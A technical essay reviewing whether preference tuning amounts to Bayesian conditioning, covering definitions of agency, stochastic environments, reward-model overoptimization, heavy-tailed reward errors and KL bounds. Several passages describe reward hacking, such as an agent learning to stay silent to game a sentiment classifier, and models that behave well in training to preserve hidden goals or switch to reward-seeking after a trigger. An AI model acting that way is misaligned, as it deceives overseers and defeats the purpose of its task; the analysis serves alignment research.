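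The next-token formula makes it hard to separate steering from predicting. A model conditioned on a high rating multiplies the probability of each token by P(high | s, t) / P(high | s), so it too favors tokens that lead toward highly rated texts. If the reward is ln P(high | y) and β is 1, RLHF has exactly the same target. A smaller β corresponds to conditioning on several independent high ratings, which explains the loss of variety. The targets therefore differ in how strongly they favor high ratings, and any difference in kind would have to come from the training.

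Christiano doubts that conditioning is safer. He argues that most of the changes people blame on RLHF already appear after supervised fine-tuning, and he sees no safety property that a model loses by predicting demonstrators in a laboratory instead of web text. Conditioning a model to do something useful also produces outputs with certain expected effects, and he regards conditioning on an action leading to some consequence as far less safe than predicting demonstrators. He worries that, under RLHF, a system selected for high reward might disempower people to obtain it, or a system with some other goal might behave well in training so that training preserves it.

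One reply to Christiano is that a model trained only to predict is "goal agnostic". It can simulate a liar without any tendency of its own to deceive, just as the laws of physics govern a liar's brain without being deceptive. Training would remove a bias toward some goal because the bias would make the model's predictions less accurate. The reply includes a thought experiment about two models that give identical answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the first to satisfy a probe that reads its internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. They train the second only to copy the first one's answers. The probe should give the first model a higher truthfulness score, but that model would be harder to understand because training has adapted its internal activity to the probe.

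The thought experiment illustrates well how identical outputs can come from different internals, but the argument about bias is not specific to prediction. Any departure from π* lowers the score under the KL-regularized objective, so preference tuning also penalizes a bias toward an unrelated goal. The target of prediction is text that someone recorded, while π* includes the reward model's mistakes, so if the reward model favors deceptive answers, π* does too. Neither kind of training penalizes a system that matches its target for the sake of some later goal. This possibility is set aside as exotic in the goal-agnostic argument, but Hubinger and colleagues list it among the things a base model might be.

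### What would count as pursuing a goal?

Part of the disagreement is about what an agent is, and published definitions give opposite verdicts on the same tuned model.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse on an icy floor goes right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese were moved to the left and the mouse knew it, the mouse would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe, by contrast, wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails the test, because it would behave as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, though, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

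Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer adapts. In the A/B example, suppose the rewarded token after A earned 1 instead of 2. The optimal probability of A would fall from 70% to 38%, and retraining would find the new optimum, but a model that had already finished training would still output A 70% of the time. Rejection sampling looked least like an agent when we compared training methods, yet its outputs would change without retraining, because it uses the reward to score every draft.

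Kenton and colleagues also consider a recommender system that picks content to maximize clicks as predicted by a model of its users. Its designers hope that relying on predicted clicks will leave it no incentive to manipulate real people, but Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the user model came from. If the designers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. By their test, the system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way. RLHF has the same structure, with a reward model fitted to past ratings, so the whole pipeline is directed at human approval even though no human scores the final round of responses.

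MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well the hypothesis of a goal predicts behavior. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. For a single decision, they consider every model of the form

π(d) = exp(U(d)/β) / (sum of exp(U/β) over all the options)

where U is the expected utility of option d. They find the β that best predicts the system's choices and subtract the score of a random guess. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

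The formula is π* with a uniform reference model. MacDermott and colleagues thus use the reward-tilted distribution to model how a goal-directed system behaves, while Korbak and colleagues use it to argue against viewing the system as a reward maximizer. If π0 is uniform, the goal-directedness of π* toward the reward also equals KL(π*‖π0), which is the size of the update on the Bayesian reading.

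The choice of baseline matters when π0 is uneven. The table below shows the measure for the earlier example of three replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The last column uses π0 as the baseline instead of the uniform distribution.

| Model | Goal-directedness, uniform baseline | Goal-directedness, π0 as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.35 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
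| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.99 |

The untuned model scores fairly high on the original measure because it mostly gives the worst reply, and MacDermott and colleagues count consistently avoiding a reward the same as pursuing it. Mild tuning cancels this tendency and brings the model closer to choosing at random. With π0 as the baseline, the score rises steadily as β falls. The right baseline depends on whether the question is what the tuned model is like or how tuning changed it.

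Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. An agent must have learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to improve results over a whole episode. Butlin concludes that base models aren't agents, since their outputs never affect their inputs during training. Systems that learn which of several options gives the most reward in a situation that never changes generally aren't agents either.

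That last case is the bandit setting, which is how specialists describe RLHF. An RLHF model therefore fails Butlin's test if the action is a whole response. It passes if the action is a token, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one and training credits early tokens for rewards that arrive later. The model in the A/B example learns to say A because A gives access to a token worth 2. But with one response per prompt, as in InstructGPT, training contains no information about how a response affects the user's next message, so by this standard the model is an agent with respect to its own text but not the conversation. Jaques and colleagues' chatbots, whose training counted users' reactions in later turns, would be agents in both respects.

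Butlin also holds that a system trained by supervised learning to copy an agent is not itself an agent, however exact the copy, and that an agent remains one after its training stops. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so a DPO model would fail Butlin's test even if it had the same output distribution as a PPO model that passed. The table applies the three tests to systems that all sample from the same π*.

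| System | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO model after training | Not an agent by itself | Same score for all three | Agent, if each token is an action |
| Offline DPO model after training | Not an agent by itself | Same score for all three | Not an agent |
| Reference model with rejection sampling | Adapts when the scores change | Same score for all three | Not an agent |

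All three systems share π*, so no property of π* could settle these differences. Kenton and colleagues' test is probably the most useful for safety, because a system that adapts to changed consequences can find new ways to reach an outcome after its developers block the old ones. Butlin's test depends on where a system came from, so it could classify two models differently even if they behaved identically in every situation.

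Stricter definitions require particular computations. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something like acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. These definitions would separate a network that works out the consequences of saying A from one that has a habit of saying it, but applying them requires looking inside the network.

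Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a person in words that the consequences of an action have changed. The same is true of a tuned language model, since its prompt can describe a new situation while its weights stay fixed. If its answers change to suit the new consequences, the model passes their test without retraining. It could pass because the network itself has a goal, or because it predicts a goal-directed Assistant, who would also change its answers when it had reason to. Marks and colleagues suggest that behavior very unlike that of any person or character in the training data would count against the second explanation, the persona account. The clearest sign of a goal in the network itself would be an output that raises the reward, that no such character would plausibly write, and that the model abandons when it learns that the scoring has changed. A later section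 covers experiments that measure reward-seeking.

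## Does the equivalence hold when the model acts in an environment?

The derivations so far assume that the model writes everything after the prompt. A distribution over responses and a policy for choosing tokens are then the same object, because any reweighting of responses corresponds exactly to some set of next-token probabilities.

An agent shares its transcript with others. It writes a query and a search engine writes the results, or it asks a question and a user answers. The probability of the whole transcript, called a trajectory, then has two kinds of factor:

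P(τ) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the transcript up to step t, aₜ is what the model writes next, and p describes how the environment responds. Training can change the policy π but not p, whereas reweighting trajectories by exp(r/β) changes both.

Reweighting inputs from outside the model does no harm in two cases. The first is the prompt, which comes before the model's first choice, so π*(y | x) is the same whether or not we reweight prompts. The second is an environment that always gives the same reply to the same input, as a calculator does, so there is nothing for reweighting to change. The equivalence breaks down when the model makes a choice and chance affects what follows.

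### When chance writes the second token

In the previous section's A/B example, β was 0.5. B always gave a reward of 0.5, while A led to a second token that gave a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Because the model wrote the second token, tuning could raise the probability of the rewarded outcome from 10% to 86%. Suppose instead that a slot machine produces the second token, and the odds stay at 10% whatever the model does.

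Conditioning on high reward still gives A a probability of 70%, because it treats the environment's tokens the same way as the model's. But the policy can only choose between A and B, and A's average reward is now 0.2. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives A a weight of exp(0.2/0.5) ≈ 1.49 and B a weight of 2.72, so it chooses A with probability 35%.

| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
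|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Conditioned on high reward | 70% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| KL-regularized optimum, machine fixed | 35% | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The conditioned policy does worse than the untuned model. It appears to earn 1.35 in the reweighted trajectories, but there the machine pays out 86% of the time after A.

Levine explains the error as assuming that the agent has some control over the environment, subject only to a penalty for using it. Such an agent gambles on small chances of large rewards and discounts unlikely disasters. With β = 0.5, an action that earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 10 otherwise has a conditioned value of 0.95, although its average reward is −0.1.

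The same thing can happen in conversation. A text predictor conditioned on a support chat ending well will predict an easygoing customer as well as a competent agent. It may then produce replies that only an easygoing customer would accept.

### Levine's repair

Levine removes the error by restricting the search to trajectory distributions in which the environment behaves as it really does. Only the policy may vary. Levine's version uses a uniform prior over actions, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) puts a prior policy in its place, which gives the KL-regularized objective. With π0 as that prior, we can compute the optimum backward from the last step:

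Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β · ln Σ π0(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. Conditioning on high reward changes only the first line of the recursion, replacing E[V(s′)] with β · ln E[exp(V(s′)/β)]. This kind of average gives extra weight to the best outcomes, which is appropriate for the model's own later choices because the model can control them. The repaired recursion uses it only for those choices, in the second line, and takes an ordinary average over the environment's transitions.

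At each step, the repaired policy still looks like a posterior with exp(Q/β) as the likelihood. But if O is the event that things turn out well, the probability of O given A must be the average over outcomes, which is 0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9 · 1 ≈ 6.36 up to a constant factor. The repaired policy instead uses 1.49, the geometric mean of the same numbers. So it reweights π0 by the expected consequences of each action, which is different from conditioning on good consequences.

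### Which equivalence survives?

The identity for J from the derivation of the optimum still holds for every policy:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(P_π‖P*)

P_π is the distribution of trajectories that π produces in the real environment, and P* is the reference model's trajectory distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). The environment's factors appear in both and cancel in their ratio. Maximizing J is therefore still variational inference, with P* as the posterior.

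However, no policy can match P*, because that would require changing the slot machine's odds. A flexible enough network can reduce the divergence to zero in single-response tuning, but here even the best policy has a divergence of 0.77 nats. Copying the action probabilities of P*, with A at 70%, raises the divergence to 1.02 nats, because that policy reaches the machine more often, and the machine's real odds differ from its odds under P*.

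This also makes the direction of the KL divergence matter, even for a network that can represent any policy. If training minimizes the forward KL(P*‖P_π), the solution is exactly the 70% policy. A developer could reach this policy by sampling many trajectories from the reference model, weighting each by exp(r/β), and training only on the tokens the model produced. The resulting policy imitates risky choices that happened to turn out well. Conditioning on a reward, as decision transformers do, can be worse. Only A can yield a reward of 2, so a model conditioned on that reward always chooses A and gets 0.2 on average.

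Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives a second identity. A policy's shortfall in J equals β times the divergence of its trajectories from those of the repaired optimum, with both running in the real environment. So there is still a target distribution that training approaches, and a policy can reach it. The target just isn't the reference distribution reweighted by reward. For each trajectory,

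β · ln(P_opt(τ)/P₀(τ)) = r(τ) + ξ(τ) − V(s₀)

where P_opt and P₀ are the trajectory distributions of the optimum and the reference model, and V(s₀) is the value at the start. The new term, ξ, is a correction for luck that averages to zero under any policy. After A, the machine is worth 0.2 on average. If it pays 2, the correction is −1.8, and if it pays nothing, the correction is +0.2. Either way the sum is 0.2, so training makes lucky and unlucky trajectories that start with A rarer by the same factor. A posterior would have shifted the odds between them by a factor of 55.

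Tuning can even make a trajectory that earns no reward more probable. In one of Liu's constructions, an agent repeatedly chooses between quitting, which earns nothing, and continuing, which leads to a large reward half of the time and otherwise back to the same choice. The optimal policy continues more often than the reference policy, so a path that always continues but never reaches the reward becomes more probable relative to the reference with every step.

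DPO has the same problem. Some early attempts to apply it to agents treated tool outputs as text the model had written. With enough comparisons, that would teach a model in the A/B example to choose A 70% of the time and to expect a payout 86% of the time. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) instead counts only the model's own tokens, and states that the resulting loss is valid only if the environment is deterministic. With the slot machine, a lucky A and an unlucky A have the same implicit reward, so this loss can't account for raters preferring the lucky one.

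*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) traces the problem to the normalizing constant Z, because a trajectory has a separate Z for each state it passes through, not just for the prompt. All but the first cancel in a deterministic environment, but the correction for luck in the transitions remains when the environment is stochastic.

### A decision-maker or a model of text

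Robert Kirk, a doctoral student in reinforcement learning, commented on the blog version of Korbak's argument, asking whether its conclusions would hold for a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person during tuning, since the task then involves more than producing the right distribution of outputs. Kirk added that future systems will probably act over many steps, and that we do want a policy for those systems.

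Korbak conceded that this case distinguishes policies from generative models. One can still view a policy as a collection of distributions, one for each state, but each would probably collapse onto its best action, which is arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning. Korbak saw the remaining question as a philosophical choice between viewing a language model as a decision-maker and viewing it as a model of text. Kirk was unconvinced and replied that language models matter to alignment research as stand-ins for future agents.

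The choice of what to build is open, but the equivalence fails in the slot machine example whichever choice is made. In single-response tuning, "condition on high reward" and "maximize reward minus the penalty" describe the same distribution. With the slot machine, they give 70% and 35%, respectively. A model trained close to the optimum chooses according to expected consequences, which is closer to goal pursuit than to conditioning. It could still do so by predicting a sensible character who avoids bad gambles, so this doesn't change what the previous section said about mechanism.

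### What the inference view leaves out about exploration

Levine's repair assumes that the environment's probabilities are known. Often an agent has to learn them, and some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide. Tarbouriech and colleagues' corridor example showed that exponentiated rewards don't represent the value of this information. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu make the same point in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* with a problem that has no delayed consequences.

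An agent chooses repeatedly among, say, 100 actions. One gives a reward of 1, and 98 others give slightly less. The last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Over many rounds, the agent should try the last action once, because a bad result loses 3 compared with the action that gives 1, while a good result gains 1 in every later round. Control as inference uses the last action's average reward, which is zero. With a uniform prior, the agent tries it about once in 270 rounds when β = 1 and about once in 2.2 million when β = 0.1.

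O'Donoghue and colleagues compare this with two methods that do account for the agent's uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis about the environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true, so here it has a 50% chance of trying the unknown action in the first round. K-learning changes the inference formulation to score each action by β · ln E[exp(Q/β)], where the average is over the agent's beliefs about the action's value Q. With β = 0.1 and 100 actions, it chooses the unknown action with 99% probability.

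That score is the same optimistic average that Levine's repair removed, but here it is taken over what the agent doesn't know about the environment instead of over chance outcomes. Optimism about the unknown helps because one trial answers the question and the agent can use the answer afterwards. Optimism about chance lacks this benefit, since a slot machine's next result is as uncertain as its last. In experiments on grid problems where the only reward comes at the end of a long series of penalized moves, both methods scaled well, with tables and with small neural networks, while the standard inference approach did not.

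Thompson sampling is Bayesian in a more ordinary sense than KL-regularized tuning, because its posterior is about the world. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a version for language agents in which a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know replaces the exact posterior.

KL-regularized training can still produce a model that explores. Suppose each training episode contains ten rounds and the model sees its earlier results. The state then includes what the model has learned, and the recursion includes the value of gaining information. Trying the unknown action first earns 13.5 on average, compared with 10 for always choosing the safe one. O'Donoghue and colleagues regard this full calculation as the inference problem inherent in reinforcement learning. The computation required grows exponentially with the number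 of steps the agent looks ahead, so practical methods only approximate it.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) apply the equivalence to agents built on models that outsiders can't retrain, such as GPT-5.1. Citing Korbak and colleagues, they define the target as the model's distribution over trajectories, reweighted by exp(r/β), and sample from it without changing the model.

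Their method, AMC, starts 15 runs of the same task in parallel. At one or two preset steps, a smaller trained network estimates how much reward each run will still collect. AMC then draws 15 runs from the current ones, with replacement, favoring those with high estimates, so poor runs tend to disappear and good ones continue in several copies. At the end, the researchers keep the run with the highest reward.

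The paper says in a footnote that it folds the environment's transitions into the policy and ignores actions. Its proof that reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference share an optimum therefore maximizes over all distributions of trajectories, including those that change how the environment behaves. This makes no difference if the environment is deterministic. But the paper says that tool responses may be random, and in that case its target, P*, gives A 70%, while the reinforcement learning optimum gives it 35%.

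For AMC this optimism can be justified, because it reruns the environment and discards bad results. If 15 copies of an agent all choose A, each with its own slot machine, at least one wins 79% of the time, so the best run earns 1.59 on average. If they all chose B, the best run would earn 0.5. An agent that places a real order or sends a real email gets only one run, so choosing A earns it 0.2 on average.

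AMC's theoretical target is β · ln E[exp(r/β)], but in practice Hwang and colleagues train their network to predict the plain sum of future rewards, which is simpler and worked well in their comparison. This removes some of the optimism about luck, but they restore some by training only on the best of three runs per task, or the best of eight in one environment.

They tested AMC in a simulated online shop (WebShop), a text simulator of school science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives average scores. "Best of 15" means running the model 15 times without resampling and keeping the best run.

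| Environment | Model | One run | Best of 15 | AMC, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
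| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In most rows, the larger part of the gain comes from making 15 attempts and choosing among them by score. Resampling adds a smaller but fairly consistent improvement that depends on the trained estimates. When a prompted language model rated each state instead, the results were sometimes worse than best of 15.

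In TextCraft with GPT-5.1, resampling made the results worse. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model's runs were already so good and so similar that the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish them, so AMC deleted some successful runs. This can happen even with perfect estimates. The researchers prove, for a simplified case, that resampling never lowers the average reward of the runs but can lower the highest reward. If one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other to fail, resampling with β = 1 keeps two copies of the failing run about 7% of the time.

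On SciWorld, with both methods using Qwen-2.5-3B, AMC scored higher than published results for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model's weights, once AMC used 25 runs. This makes AMC a practical substitute where retraining is impossible. The result is weak evidence that the two methods approach the same distribution, because AMC's score is that of its best run, and choosing the best run raises the score whatever distribution the runs come from.

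## Does staying close to the base model prevent exploitation of the reward?

If preference tuning conditions a predictor, a model that stays close to its reference should mostly keep behaving in ordinary ways. Developers rely on something like this when they use a KL penalty, or a fixed limit on KL divergence, to guard against errors in the reward. (With a fixed limit, the best model is still π*, with β set so that its divergence from π0 equals the limit.)

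If a behavior has probability q under π0, a model that always produces it must have a KL divergence from π0 of at least ln(1/q) nats, and conditioning π0 on the behavior achieves that minimum. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a model to always do something that π0 does once in 22,026 responses, or to do something 39% of the time that π0 does once in a trillion responses. For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues' PPO runs had targets of 3 to 12 nats. A limit of this size rules out behavior that π0 never produces, but behavior that is rare under π0 can still become common if it earns a high reward.

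### True reward as the divergence grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used most of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

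As the divergence from the initial model grew, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, even while the proxy reward was still rising. With d = √KL and fitted constants a and b, the gain in gold reward was

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller coefficient b, so their curves peaked later and higher.

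Random noise in the proxy wouldn't produce this fall. If gold rewards are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise with the same variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers will keep scoring them higher after the extra length stops helping.

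Most of these runs had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward at a given divergence didn't change. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. The penalized runs had higher proxy reward at each divergence. Since π* has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, the penalty probably brought the runs closer to the posterior, but without improving the gold reward.

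Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also keeps the model close to a recent version of itself at each update, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some regularization. By contrast, Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence from the base model. Gao and colleagues suggest a possible Bayesian explanation, in which a larger policy is a better prior but the update is the same.

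### The exact posterior can have the same fault

Better training wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where tuning reaches π* exactly. The reference model gives one of several bad outputs with a small probability ε, and otherwise gives the good one. The reward wrongly scores every bad output γ higher than the good one, so tuning multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β).

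When ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, bad outputs make up 0.27% of π* at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. The divergence at β = 0.1 is only 6.4 nats. A developer who checked the reward on samples from the reference model would find an error about once in 1,000 outputs and might well conclude that the reward was accurate.

How large a divergence is safe depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed:

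gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving further from π0 can't raise the limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern was the same when they approximated π* directly by reweighting 8,192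 sampled responses per prompt. They trained no policy, so failures of reinforcement learning can't explain the pattern.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small KL divergence gives no protection if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) The paper treats the reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Formally, exp(s·x) · P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s.

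A model can exploit such an error with rare, extreme responses. Suppose that under π0 the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that tuning raises this probability to 10/t. Those responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward, whatever t is. The table compares the divergence this requires with the divergence required when the reward is light-tailed and exceeds t with probability e^(−t) under π0.

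| t | Tuned probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from π0 needed for the same gain in reward falls toward zero as t increases. If the true value is light-tailed, a model this close to π0 has almost the same average true value as π0, so nearly all of the gain is error.

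In this case the Bayesian posterior doesn't exist, because its normalizer Z, the average of exp(r/β) under π0, is infinite for every β. The objective therefore has no maximum. A real language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores can still dominate Z.

Conditioning without a KL penalty also fails. Kwa and colleagues consider a model filtered to keep only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back toward its average under π0 as the threshold rises, because almost every response that passes a very high threshold does so through a large error. This matters for the dispute because filtering is conditioning in the strictest sense and involves no reinforcement learning.

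Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value are much less harmful. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value indefinitely. Gao and colleagues' falling curves therefore need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the true value are not independent, since the features that fool a reward model may also make the text worse.

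Current reward models may not meet the heavy-tail condition. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random tokens and on text from a chat model, and the scores were broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. In addition, the theorem shows only that harmful policies exist near π0, and training may never reach them.

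A bounded reward rules out this failure, and so does a reward that is the logarithm of a real probability, since it can't exceed zero. The failure therefore affects only rewards that adding a constant could not turn into a likelihood. But imposing a bound can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to respond to very large gains or losses.

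Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more severely. One version is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π0(y) over the tuned model's responses. In the heavy-tailed example above, this version rises from 9.2 nats at t = 100 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, while KL falls almost to zero.

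Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, Rényi penalties reduced extreme rewards and kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL penalties did, though they had artificially made the tails heavy in one of the two settings. The optimal policy under a Rényi penalty weights responses by a power of how far their reward exceeds a threshold, rather than by exp(r/β). Developers who switch would therefore lose the formula that the Bayesian reading relies on.

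### Close to the imitator, far from the person

All of these results measure distance from π0 and treat π0 as safe. But a base model only imitates the people who wrote its training data. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator doesn't keep a model close to the demonstrator, the person being imitated.

The problem starts when a predictor is trained to minimize the forward KL divergence, KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which barely penalizes giving a small probability to something the demonstrator never does. Suppose an office worker never deletes a colleague's files, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. The divergence is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the imitator is nearly perfect by this measure. A tuned model that deletes the files half of the time is only 1.6 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence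 from the worker is infinite.

KL(π‖demonstrator) can be arbitrarily large even when KL(π‖imitator) and KL(demonstrator‖imitator) are both small. The triangle inequality would limit it, but KL divergence doesn't obey that inequality.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator can't remove the 1% in new situations. Their imitator assigns a prior probability to every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions, halving it for each extra bit of program length, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor that nobody can compute exactly.

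The proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrator and adds a clause: once event E has happened, act so as to obtain high reward. If the clause takes Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior probability of the original. As long as E has never happened, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio. (The sincere helper and the pretender, who answered every training prompt alike, stayed at the same odds for the same reason.)

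When E first happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability belongs to programs that now expect reward-seeking. Theorem 1 follows: for any level of reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds it while having a divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ · ln 2 nats

for the rest of its existence. Δ is the combined length of the shortest programs that define the reward, recognize E and specify the desired level of reward, plus a constant for the search procedure. "Maximize the sum of rewards" is a short instruction, so the bound is tightest when E is also simple to describe. Before E, the agent can behave exactly like the imitator at no cost and save its whole budget.

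The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, which happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem doesn't give the size of Δ. If it were 1,000 bits, the policy would diverge from the base model by up to 693 nats, far more than developers usually allow for a single response. The result is therefore mainly a warning about long-running agents, which could accumulate that much divergence in small amounts.

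### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines, and an agent that started from the same model wrote the teacher's. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

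The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty made no difference, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore built a limit into the network of 10 or 20 nats in total per episode.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so the agent could collect more of these rewards before the episode ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less consistently.

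GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts in pairs:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The agents used most of their KL budgets in the first few replies. Mixtral gives an empty reply low probability at the start of a conversation, but after several empty replies it predicts another one, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL divergence. In Bayesian terms, the early silences are evidence that this is a transcript in which the teacher doesn't speak.

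This is why the total divergence matters more than the divergence per token. The total is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a longer conversation with the same total has a lower average and looks closer to the base model. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the same budgets, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens.

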